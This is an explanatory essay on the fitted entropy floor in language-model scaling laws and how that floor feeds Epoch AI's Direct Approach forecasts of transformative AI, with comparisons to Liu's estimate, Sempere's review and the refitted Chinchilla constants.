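Cosmopedia is the only corpus whose Hoffmann floors differ by less than half a nat between the designs. The rest of the table shows how poorly small runs determine a floor, and it shouldn't be used to rank kinds of text.

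### Separate floors for training text and test text

Larger models give a more consistent picture of how corpora differ. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six corpora with the same recipe. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the corpora ranged from educational web pages to StarCoder, which consists entirely of program code. The researchers fitted a floor for each corpus and then compared models of the same size and training length across corpora. The losses on any two corpora followed

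L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where E₀ and E₁ are the two fitted floors. The exponent κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13, so the reducible losses on two corpora were nearly proportional. The multiplier K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. These curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

Both the floor and a given model's reducible loss therefore vary between corpora. Subtracting the size and data terms fitted on one corpus from the model's loss on another won't give the second corpus's floor.

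The floor also depends on whether the test text resembles the training text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues defined a second kind of floor, the loss on one corpus that remains after unlimited training on another. Their extrapolated curves showed that this floor could be well above the one for models trained directly on the test corpus. For example, as models kept improving on web pages, they eventually improved little on code.

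In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to more than 6,000 saved versions of models with different architectures, tokenizers and training text. They fitted a separate floor for each combination of training and test text. The losses measured for one model, with 421 million parameters and about 8 billion training tokens, show how large the mismatch can be. The Pile, one of the corpora, mixes web pages with code, scientific papers and other sources.

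| Training text | Loss on C4 | Loss on The Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 |

In every column, the model trained on the test corpus has the lowest loss. On The Pile, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss 1.27 nats per token higher than one trained on The Pile, while on FineWeb-Edu, a model trained on The Pile has a loss only 0.42 higher than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The Pile includes many web pages, but FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, contains little that would teach a model to predict the rest of The Pile.

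Even a perfect model of its training text would have some extra loss on text from a different distribution, so a floor fitted to losses on that other text is higher than the other text's entropy.

The fitted floors in this study are less reliable than the measured losses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints from long training runs in place of completed shorter runs. This can distort the curve's bend, which determines the floor. For a few groups of models with the same size or the same amount of training data, they couldn't fit a curve, so they used the lowest measured loss as the floor.

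### Why some text has a lower floor

The content of a corpus affects its real entropy. The floor of a mixture is close to the average of its components' floors, weighted by each component's share of the tokens, because an ideal reader soon recognizes what kind of text a document is.

*Scaling Laws for Code* fitted Hoffmann's equation to program code and got a floor of 0.22 nats per token, about an eighth of the 1.69 for Hoffmann's own mixture, which was 4% code. Code's strict syntax and repeated variable names probably account for much of the difference. If the two floors were comparable, the other 96% of Hoffmann's mixture would have a floor of 1.75, so the code would lower the total by 0.06 nats. This is only a rough estimate because the tokenizers differ.

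Duplicates also lower the floor, as repeated articles lowered the compression scores. The size of the effect depends on how researchers score the model, since a copy barely lowers the loss when the original is outside the context window and the model hasn't memorized it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared losses across test sets and found that models trained on The Pile followed a slightly different curve from models trained on a deduplicated version. They did not report how much of that difference came from the floors.

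Random strings raise the floor. An identifier made of 32 random hexadecimal digits contains 128 bits. A 3,000-character web page with 0.6 bits per character contains 1,800 bits, so adding one such identifier raises the page's average to 0.64. A filter that removes identifiers, broken formatting and misread scans would lower a corpus's entropy without changing its sentences.

AI-written text can have higher or lower entropy than human writing, depending on the model that produced it. A large model trained to follow instructions tends to write predictable prose, which may explain why Cosmopedia had the lowest or second-lowest fixed-ratio floor with either equation. Text sampled from a very weak model can be harder to predict than human text, because the model spreads its probability over many continuations that a person wouldn't write.

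### What the Chinchilla floor is in bits per character

Longer tokens raise a floor measured in nats per token, even when the text stays the same. Tokenizers typically start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most common adjacent pair into a new token until they reach a chosen vocabulary size, so a larger vocabulary takes more merges and usually has longer tokens.

*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports measured token lengths on English text for five tokenizers. The last column below shows what a true floor of 0.6 bits per byte would be in nats per token for each tokenizer.

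| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Floor in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3, with 90% of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3, with 75% of its vocabulary disabled | 4.16 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3, full vocabulary of 128,000 | 4.57 | 1.90 |
| SuperBPE, which allows tokens of several words | 6.16 | 2.56 |

Switching between two versions of the same tokenizer would change the floor in nats per token by an amount that covers most of the range of fitted Chinchilla floors. A floor in these units is therefore hard to interpret without the average token length for the same text.

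For the Chinchilla mixture, 4.0 to 4.8 characters per token is a reasonable range. The original floor and the main refit then become:

| Floor in nats per token | Bits per character at 4.0 characters per token | Bits per character at 4.8 characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69, original fit | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1.82, main refit | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The assumed token length changes the result by about 0.1 bits per character, twice as much as the correction to the fit does. The converted floors overlap Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 for contexts of 100 letters, but this only weakly supports them because the texts and character sets differ.

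Converting the loss to another unit multiplies E, A and B by the same number and leaves the exponents unchanged, so the fitted floor E stays the same share of the loss. Measuring the training data in bytes instead of tokens only rescales B, so E doesn't change.

### What bits per byte can and cannot fix

Researchers who compare tokenizers now often report loss in bits per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues did so for 1,308 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Most were Byte Latent Transformers, which read and predict bytes but group them into longer segments inside the network. This design let the team change the average segment length without changing the vocabulary.

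Even in bits per byte, the loss at a given compute budget depended on the segment length, and the best length became shorter as the budget grew. The text's entropy per byte is the same for all these models, but their loss curves approach it at different rates. Fits over a limited range could therefore produce different floors in bits per byte for the same text.

A comparison between tokenizers also needs context windows that cover the same amount of text. A window of 2,048 tokens holds about 8,500 bytes with the tokenizer that averages 4.16 bytes per token and 12,600 with SuperBPE. A model with longer tokens therefore has more preceding text in its window, which makes the next text easier to predict. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model 8,192 bytes of context.

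A model can usually produce the same string through several sequences of tokens, but researchers normally count only the probability of the sequence the tokenizer produces. The resulting estimate is slightly higher than the model's true surprisal for the string, though it is still an upper bound on the text's entropy. An ideal predictor would give the other sequences no probability, so this gap would disappear.

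Another correction, proposed in 2024, subtracts the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency from the model's loss. Its inventors called the result "vocabulary-insensitive". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes this, although the corrected loss had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across the models in the 2024 work.

The correction can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a source writes a random sequence of the words AB and CD, choosing each with probability 1/2. If tokens are single letters, an ideal predictor that knows where words begin averages 0.5 bits per token. The simple predictor averages 2 bits because the four letters are equally common, so the corrected loss is −1.5. If tokens are whole words, both predictors average 1 bit per token and the corrected loss is zero. The corrected loss changes even though the ideal predictor averages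 0.5 bits per letter in both cases.

A large vocabulary can also hurt small models for reasons unrelated to the unit. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) studied networks that started at about 250,000 parameters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have made their input and output tables much larger than the rest of the network, so the study used 2,048 tokens. If a fit includes small models with most of their parameters in these tables, their extra loss can change the shape of the fitted curve and therefore the floor.

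Measuring in bits per byte also doesn't make results comparable across different texts or context lengths. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes, and a longer context could lower it. This floor is only 0.044 bits per byte below Kimi-K2-Base's score, the same as the gap between Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, another large model in the comparison.

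### A floor for a two-layer network

A fitted floor can also include uncertainty that a better network would remove. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's equation to transformers with only two layers and a 100-token context, trained on FineWeb-Edu. The fitted floor was 2.80 nats per token, or 0.90 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token, which is well above what large models already achieve on ordinary English.

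Short contexts explain some of the difference. With a window of 100 tokens, the first ten positions make up a tenth of the positions averaged in the loss, compared with 0.5% for a window of 2,048. Even the last position has only 99 tokens before it. An ideal predictor would therefore also have a higher loss with the shorter window.

But short contexts can't explain most of it. A context of 512 bytes is about 110 tokens, and Kimi-K2-Base achieved 0.638 bits per byte with that much context. The texts differ, but a gap of about 0.26 bits per character suggests that the main problem is that the network has only two layers. Widening them doesn't give it more steps to combine information.

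Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a larger model on the same kind of text. This 12-layer Llama model, with 417 million parameters, reached a loss of 2.90 nats per token on FineWeb-Edu after about 8 billion tokens. Its vocabulary was larger than that of the two-layer models, so its tokens were probably longer and harder to predict. If the text's entropy were 2.80 nats per token, this modest model could have lowered its loss by only another 0.1.

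In the refitted Chinchilla equation, a model of that size and training length has a reducible loss of about 1 nat. The reducible loss on FineWeb-Edu may be quite different, but it would have to be about 0.1 nats for 2.80 to be the floor. So the fitted constant almost certainly includes a large part of the two-layer network's own error.

### Artificial text of graded complexity

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial text that they made progressively more like English. Their simplest source was a bigram model, which samples each token based only on the previous one. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in FineWeb-Edu, removed those that occurred five times or fewer, and generated text from the remaining 33 million pairs. For more complex sources, they trained transformers with one, two or four layers on FineWeb-Edu and sampled text from them.

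They estimated each source's entropy by fitting separate curves for fixed model sizes and fixed amounts of data, then taking the lowest limit of any curve:

| Source | Lowest fitted limit in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.18 |

This order is expected, because a source that uses more of the preceding text gives a good predictor more information about what comes next. A source with a higher floor can still be easier to learn. The average size exponent was 0.98 for models trained on bigram text, 0.55 for the one-layer source and 0.50 for the two-layer source, so the reducible loss fell much faster with model size on bigram text.

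The limits are only rough estimates of entropy, because each still includes the loss from a finite model size or a finite amount of data. This may explain why the lowest limit for FineWeb-Edu is 3.18, while the equation that extrapolates both model size and data gives 2.80.

Text from the four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as text from the two-layer one. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that their two-layer learners may have been unable to distinguish the two sources. If so, these curves measured what the learners could detect, and a source with more structure would appear to have the same floor.

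Barkeshli and colleagues note that the bigram model's true entropy can be calculated exactly from its table of 33 million pairs, but their figure of 5.40 is the fitted limit. Comparing it with the exact value would show how much error the extrapolation adds even when the source is very simple.

They consider the same calculation infeasible for text from a transformer, because the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with sequence length. Adding up every possible sequence would be infeasible for that reason, but a good estimate takes much less computation. The transformer gives a probability to each token it generates, so its average surprisal on its own samples converges to its entropy. If surprisal varies by about 3 nats from token to token, a million tokens would give the entropy to within about 0.003 nats.

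The random walks used by Barkeshli and colleagues would provide an even cleaner test, because their entropy rate can be calculated from the number of links at each point. For one network, with 8,192 points and 53,292 links, the rate is about 2.6 nats per step. A predictor that counts the steps it has seen would have an expected loss of about E + B/D, where E is exactly this entropy. The curves they fitted to the transformers' losses had typical errors of about 0.0001 nats when they varied model size, compared with 0.02 for real text. With so little noise, even a small error in the fitted floor would be easy to detect. A good result would still not prove that the method works for English, because each step of a random walk depends only on the current point, so the walk has none of the long-range structure of prose.

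### Whether the floor belongs to language or to the model

Some critics of forecasts based on the Chinchilla floor argue that E is the loss that one architecture, trained with one method on one dataset, would approach at infinite scale, not a property of language. Another architecture could have a lower limit, so in their view 1.69 isn't necessarily the entropy of text, and a model near it may still have more to learn.

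The two-layer result shows that this can happen, but the loss of an ideal predictor depends only on the text and the information available, not on any architecture. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* writes this loss as H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the output Y given the input X. As a class of models becomes more flexible, its best possible loss should approach H(Y|X), if training can find the right model.

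A poor architecture can only raise the true limit of a learning curve, but fitting errors can move the estimated limit in either direction. If reliable measurements showed that two architectures had different limits on the same text and context, the lower limit would be closer to the entropy.

There is some evidence that good modern architectures behave similarly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries information forward in a compact running state instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. At about 420 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, both had losses of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu, 2.75 on The Pile and 3.17 on C4 when trained on the same corpus. At about 365 million parameters, their losses differed by at most 0.02.

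Two architectures that work so differently could easily have had different losses, so their agreement makes it less likely that these scores depend heavily on details of the transformer. But the models were still far from any plausible floor. Their loss curves could separate at larger scales, and both designs could fail to learn the same patterns.

Another result from the same study supports the reply less strongly than it seems to. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted each model's loss on test questions against its loss on ordinary text, changing the training data shifted the curve by an area of 0.22 (in units based on bits per byte), compared with 0.02 for the architecture and 0.01 for the tokenizer. But an architecture could lower both losses together, moving a model along the same curve without shifting it, so the small shifts don't show that the architectures have the same floor.

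The fitted floor of 1.69 isn't a constant of the English language. It can be read as the entropy of Hoffmann's training mixture only if large transformers have no substantial error that persists at infinite scale. The similar losses of Llama and Mamba make that assumption more plausible but don't establish it. A new architecture that predicted the same text better at every scale would be evidence against it.

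## How AI forecasts turn a target loss into a date

A loss-target forecast starts from a loss at which a language model should have some important ability. A scaling law gives the training compute needed to reach that loss, and trends in spending and technology give the year when developers will have that much compute. The main example is Epoch AI's Direct Approach. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) introduced it to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

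Earlier forecasts estimated the necessary compute by comparing computers with brains. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", gave a median date of 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Barnett and Besiroglu objected that Cotra's compute range spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that such models predict little that anyone can test before human-level AI arrives.

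### From indistinguishable text to competence

The Direct Approach assumes that if nobody can tell a model's output from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model must have learned to program, at least in a functional sense, if it writes long, original programs that resemble those on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they compile. The converse doesn't hold, since a Go program can play extremely well in a style that no human would use.

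K-performance measures indistinguishability as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably tell the model from the expert. In chess, a sample could be one move. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify a program, they will rarely be able to do so from a single game, because most games are shorter than that. The program should then play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

For language models, the samples are tokens. Epoch chose writing scientific papers as the task because it considers automated science the most likely way for software alone to be transformative. The premise is a little weaker for this task, because a paper reports work done outside the text, and a model could convincingly describe an experiment that nobody ran. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, which would help catch such a fabrication, but to make their forecast they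 have to quantify how well real judges perform.

### From divergence to a token count

If the fitted floor E is the entropy of text, the reducible loss L − E is the KL divergence between model and text, in nats per token. It is also the average rate at which an ideal judge reading the text gains evidence that the model didn't write it.

For example, the toy source from the first section repeats the previous letter with probability 0.5 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.25, while a slightly wrong model of it uses 0.4 and 0.3. A judge who knows these probabilities starts at even odds and reads letters that all come from either the source or the model. Each repeat multiplies the odds in favour of the source by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and each switch multiplies them by 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.83. The judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, which is 90% confidence. Abraham Wald described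 this procedure, called a sequential probability ratio test, in 1945.

When the letters really come from the source, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

0.5 × ln 1.25 + 0.5 × ln 0.833 = 0.0204 nats per letter

which is the KL divergence. The judge stops at +ln 9, or 2.197, in 90% of cases and at −2.197 in the other 10%, so the average stopping point is 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.76. Getting there at 0.0204 nats per letter takes about 86 letters. For a language model, the same reasoning gives

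tokens needed by an ideal judge ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token with the 2022 constants, so an ideal judge would need only seven tokens.

Tokens in real text depend on the ones before them, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as stationary and ergodic. Under that assumption, evidence still builds up at a steady average rate over a long text.

The formula also uses the divergence for a judge reading human text. A judge reading the model's text requires the divergence in the other direction, which the training loss doesn't give. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) points this out and treats the two divergences as equal when the model is close to human text. They are 0.0204 and 0.0201 in the toy example, but 1.27 and 0.60 for the overconfident model in the first section, which assigns probability 0.98 to a repeat. The approximation is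 therefore poor for bad models but probably adequate for the very good ones that the forecast is about.

### Allowing for human judges

No human reader knows the exact probabilities of the next word. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's confidence moves in the same direction as the ideal judge's but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor s:

k-performance ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E)

They also describe a judge who notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence, which leads to nearly the same result.

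Epoch AI had no reliable measurements of s, so it polled its own staff. Their estimates gave a distribution with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. At the median, Chinchilla's text would pass as human for about 370 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The researchers would then compare the number of words volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the true probability of a phrase under human writing, and suggests asking volunteers to distinguish between text from two language models instead, since both sets of probabilities would be available.

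Liu also made a rough estimate of the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time, after reading what Liu estimates as 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with an estimated reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4 and got a slowdown between 5 and 14.

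That calculation treats all the evidence as favouring the right answer, but the evidence misled players in 30% to 40% of games. Subtracting those cases, as the factor of 0.8 does in the formula above, gives a range of about 12 to 85, which includes Epoch's median. This range is still only a rough guide, because the game used several bots and the players were not trained judges.

The slowdown factor also weakens the premise that indistinguishable text implies competence. Suppose a model's 5,600-token paper just passes as an expert's with a human judge whose slowdown factor is 53. The paper contains 93 nats of evidence that a model wrote it, and an ideal judge would have needed only 1.76. The model may still be as good a scientist as the expert if the human judge missed only odd word choices, but not if the judge missed errors of reasoning. The formula also makes transformative AI look easier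 to build when the judge is less perceptive.

### From the target loss to compute

The Chinchilla law connects the reducible loss to compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and the best split between model size and data, Liu gives it as

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is training compute in FLOPs. Doubling the k-performance means halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times as much compute. A tenfold increase takes about 3 million times as much.

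Epoch estimates that an average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, a model's reducible loss would have to be 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 = 0.017 nats per token to pass at that length. The formula gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs for that loss. Epoch's staff were unsure how long the text should be. Their 80% interval for the required k-performance runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. At that median, the reducible loss must fall to 0.0044 nats per token, which takes about 10³⁵ FLOPs.

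The forecast depends on the floor, E, because the target loss is defined by its distance from E. A model with a loss equal to E would have no reducible loss, so its k-performance would be infinite, but reaching that loss would take infinite compute. The forecast only requires the model's loss to be close enough to E that a judge can't identify the model within the chosen length of text.

The calculation doesn't need a value for E. The size and data terms of the scaling law give L − E directly, and Epoch's simulation varies the four constants in those terms but not E. The result still depends on E indirectly, because E and the exponents were estimated in the same fit, and a different E would have come with different exponents.

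The formula also requires the reducible loss to equal the true divergence. If E includes some error that transformers can't remove at any scale, a judge can use that error as evidence however large the model is. The formula would then overestimate the k-performance of large models.

Either way, the extrapolation is very long. Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 nats per token is almost 60 times the median target. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to runs smaller than Chinchilla, so those runs were even further from the target.

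### From compute to a year

Epoch's simulation draws a compute requirement at random and then projects how much compute developers will have each year. Its main inputs for the projection are:

| Input | Epoch's default |
|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2023 | $61 million |
| Growth in that cost | 34% to 91% a year in the model's specification; 146% to 246% in the main text |
| Limit on that cost | 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product |
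| Compute per dollar in 2023 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
| Improvement from specialized hardware | About 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, up to a factor of 250 |
| Improvement in algorithms | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, multiplied by an adjustment factor with a median of about 0.66 |

The two ranges for growth in spending probably reflect an update in October 2023, when Epoch replaced the slower one. The rate of algorithmic progress comes from computer vision, and the adjustment factor allows for a different rate of progress in language models. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given performance, the simulation treats this as a doubling of "effective" compute.

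Epoch's simulation also lowers the probability of compute requirements below or slightly above 10²⁵ FLOPs, because developers had already used that much compute without producing transformative AI.

Epoch makes a second adjustment to the compute requirement, which Barnett and Besiroglu describe as a soft upper bound because imitating scientists closely would be enough to automate science, but other methods may need less compute. Epoch thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models of this kind remain dominant. It therefore moves each requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOPs, keeping five sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. This correction is based on judgement and has a large effect, reducing 10³⁵ to about 10³².

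A rough calculation with these inputs gives a date in the 2030s. In 2023, $61 million bought 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is 6.7 orders of magnitude below the adjusted median requirement. Spending at the slower growth rate adds about 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms add 0.27 and specialized hardware adds 0.10. Together they would close the gap in less than 12 years. General improvements in chips would shorten that time, while the limits on spending and algorithms would lengthen it.

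Convergence Analysis, a research organization that examined the model in May 2024, reports that the model gives a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. In the remaining 21% of simulations, effective compute doesn't reach the requirement this century.

Other versions of the model gave different results. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists an earlier default median of 2036, while Epoch's page for the model gives a median of 2029, with a 57% probability by 2030 and 91% by 2100.

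Epoch says these dates illustrate what current trends imply and are not its researchers' overall view. The upper bound applies to compute, not to the date, which could be too early if the trends slow down or too late if someone finds a method that needs less compute.

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. A reader objected that such forecasts turn an upper bound into an overall estimate. Barnett disagreed and gave a personal distribution centred on about 10³² FLOPs using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. That centre is almost the same as Epoch's adjusted median.

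### Two hundred years of world GDP

Liu used the same test and the same scaling law in January 2024 but reached a very different conclusion. Liu counts artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived when a model can write a 4,000-word scientific paper that passes as human-written. Liu assumes a slowdown of 10 and a judge who decides at odds of 10 to 1.

By this calculation, GPT-4 would pass as human for about 150 words. A model that could do so for a paper, which is 27 times longer, would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, which puts the cost of the new model at $2 × 10¹⁶, or about 200 years of world GDP. If world GDP grew by 2% a year and half of it went to the project, the model would be finished in 2133.

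| | Epoch's median values | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Length that must pass as human | 21,000 tokens | About 4,800 tokens |
| Slowdown factor | 53 | 10 |
| Reducible loss needed, nats per token | 0.0044 | 0.005 |
| Compute from the scaling law | 9 × 10³⁴ FLOPs | 4 × 10³⁴ FLOPs |
| Adjustment for an upper bound | Down to about 10³² FLOPs | None |
| Compute per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in 2023, then rising | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, constant |
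| Progress in algorithms | Yes | No |

The two forecasts have almost the same target for reducible loss, because Liu assumes a more perceptive judge but a shorter text, and these differences nearly offset each other. Liu also assumes a lower price for compute than Epoch does. At Epoch's 2023 price, the compute would cost about 1,000 years of world GDP.

The difference comes mainly from progress in hardware and algorithms, which Liu leaves out. If no limits slowed the trends in the rough calculation above, effective compute would reach Liu's requirement around 2039, even without Epoch's downward adjustment. The adjustment moves Epoch's date several years earlier still.

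Liu concludes that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT and will need something more, such as better architecture or data. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast, which counts such improvements as algorithmic progress. But the forecast then relies on a rate measured in computer vision continuing for many years, and on the improvements being just as effective when a model is within a few thousandths of a nat of the floor, which is far closer than anyone has tested.

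### Sempere's review

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it. Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and asked the researchers to make that clearer.

Sempere called E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can only estimate it by fitting it along with the law's other constants. Later refits support this concern, since estimates of E from the same Chinchilla runs range from 1.46 to 1.91. However, Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would continue to hold, and thought it acceptable for a forecast to assume that they would.

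Another objection is to the assumption that a judge stops with almost exactly the chosen confidence. If a model's text is nearly perfect but contains a rare, obvious mistake, one token can take the judge from doubt to certainty. Suppose a model writes exactly like a person except that one token in 1,000 is gibberish. The divergence is 0.001 nats per token, so the formula gives about 1,760 tokens at 90% confidence. An ideal judge would need about 890 tokens on average when reading the model and 2,200 when reading a person. The formula's result is about twice the first figure and 20% below the second, which fits Sempere's expectation that this assumption would not cause much error.

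The slowdown factor has a more serious problem. Sempere argued that people who update too slowly could notice this and correct for it, and that real judges probably also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. A judge with a slowdown of 53 who feels 90% sure has seen evidence worth odds of 9⁵³ to 1, and would almost never be wrong. After a few rounds with feedback, the judge would learn to stop much sooner. A judge who doesn't notice 98% of the evidence can be right exactly 90% of the time when 90% sure, so this version of the assumption is more plausible.

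Sempere was also unsure whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries fit the ergodic assumption, which matters because scientific papers are Epoch's target.

Epoch posted the review without a reply. Barnett and Besiroglu thank Sempere in the current version of their paper, which cites a web page they visited two weeks after the review. They keep all three assumptions, conceding that language isn't really stationary or ergodic but defending the approximation as useful. They also acknowledge that the form and constants of the scaling law are uncertain, and say the required k-performance may be a larger source of uncertainty.

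### When models learn more than text prediction

Epoch AI disabled the interactive controls on the Direct Approach page in March 2024, when it updated its website. Its later model of the economic effects of AI, *GATE* (2025), lets users change the requirements for full automation. Epoch AI warns that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than the general patterns it produces.

Developers have put more effort into training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks. This can make the model better at mathematics or programming while making its text less like human writing, so its loss on human text may rise as its abilities improve. A target loss is then a poor guide to when those abilities will appear.

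Recent progress fits this concern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a more direct example of a reasoning model, released by OpenAI in 2025, that was better than its predecessor despite having less pretraining.

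These developments don't contradict the upper bound on compute, because Barnett and Besiroglu expected there might be routes that need less compute than close imitation. But the dates assume that the largest training budgets go towards lowering the loss. According to Transformer, companies lacked the computing resources to scale up pretraining while also running their models and experimenting with new ones, although those constraints have begun to change. If developers keep using a growing share of compute for other things, models could become transformative before 2033 and still not reach the target loss until much later.

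## How the choice of floor moves the forecast date

Epoch AI built the Direct Approach on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. A later refit of the same training runs raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token and made the exponents steeper. Epoch's announcement of the refit, *Chinchilla Scaling*, said that many results based on the original constants might need revising, and listed Epoch's own upper bound on compute among the work that had used them. The shift in the forecast date depends on how much compute each fit requires to reach the target and how quickly developers gain compute.

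### The compute needed for a given reducible loss

In Hoffmann's equation, the reducible loss R = L − E is the sum of a size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β. Training takes about C = 6ND FLOPs, so a developer on a fixed budget who wants 1% more parameters has to accept about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the size term by α percent, and the missing tokens enlarge the data term by β percent. At the best split, these two effects cancel:

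α × size term = β × data term

The terms add up to R, so the size term must be βR/(α + β) and the data term αR/(α + β). Solving for N and D gives

N = [A(α + β) / (βR)]^(1/α)

D = [B(α + β) / (αR)]^(1/β)

Compute is 6 times the product of the parameter count and the token count, so it scales as R^−(1/α + 1/β). The sum 1/α + 1/β is 6.5 for the original fit with rounded constants and 5.6 for the refit.

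At a gap of 0.1 nats per token above the floor, the best model in the original fit has 427 billion parameters and 69 trillion training tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. In the refit, it has 265 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens, which takes 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Most of the 24-fold difference in compute comes from the number of tokens, because the refit changed the data exponent more than any other constant.

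The table also gives the compute in FLOPs for smaller gaps. The last two columns use the refits in *Chinchilla Scaling*, first without the five outlier runs and then with them.

| Gap above the floor | Original fit, rounded | Original fit, full precision | Refit | Refit with the five odd runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.01 | 5.7 × 10³² | 3.1 × 10³² | 3.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
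| 0.001 | 1.9 × 10³⁹ | 8.9 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10³⁶ | 2.6 × 10³⁴ |

Reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 24 times as much compute under the rounded original fit as under the refit. The ratio is about 190 for a gap of 0.01 and about 1,500 for 0.001, growing by a factor of eight each time the gap shrinks tenfold. Rounding accounts for only a factor of about two.

Epoch's median target is a gap of 0.0044 nats per token. Reaching it would take 1.2 × 10³⁵ FLOPs under the original fit and 3.0 × 10³² under the refit, about 400 times less. Both figures assume unlimited text. Training would require over three million times as many tokens as Chinchilla used under the original fit, and about 17,000 times as many under the refit.

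The refit also cuts Chinchilla's estimated gap above the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. With Epoch's median slowdown factor, Chinchilla's text would then pass as human for about 600 tokens instead of 370.

### Targets that move with the floor and targets that don't

If the target is a fixed gap above the floor, a higher floor means an earlier forecast date, because the target rises with the floor. A gap of 0.1 means a total loss of 1.79 in the original fit and 1.92 in the refit, and 1.92 is much easier to reach. A higher floor does not always mean an earlier date for other kinds of target.

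For a fixed total loss, the effect is reversed once the target is low enough:

| Total loss | Original fit, rounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 2.00 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1.90 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.85 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.80 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Unreachable |

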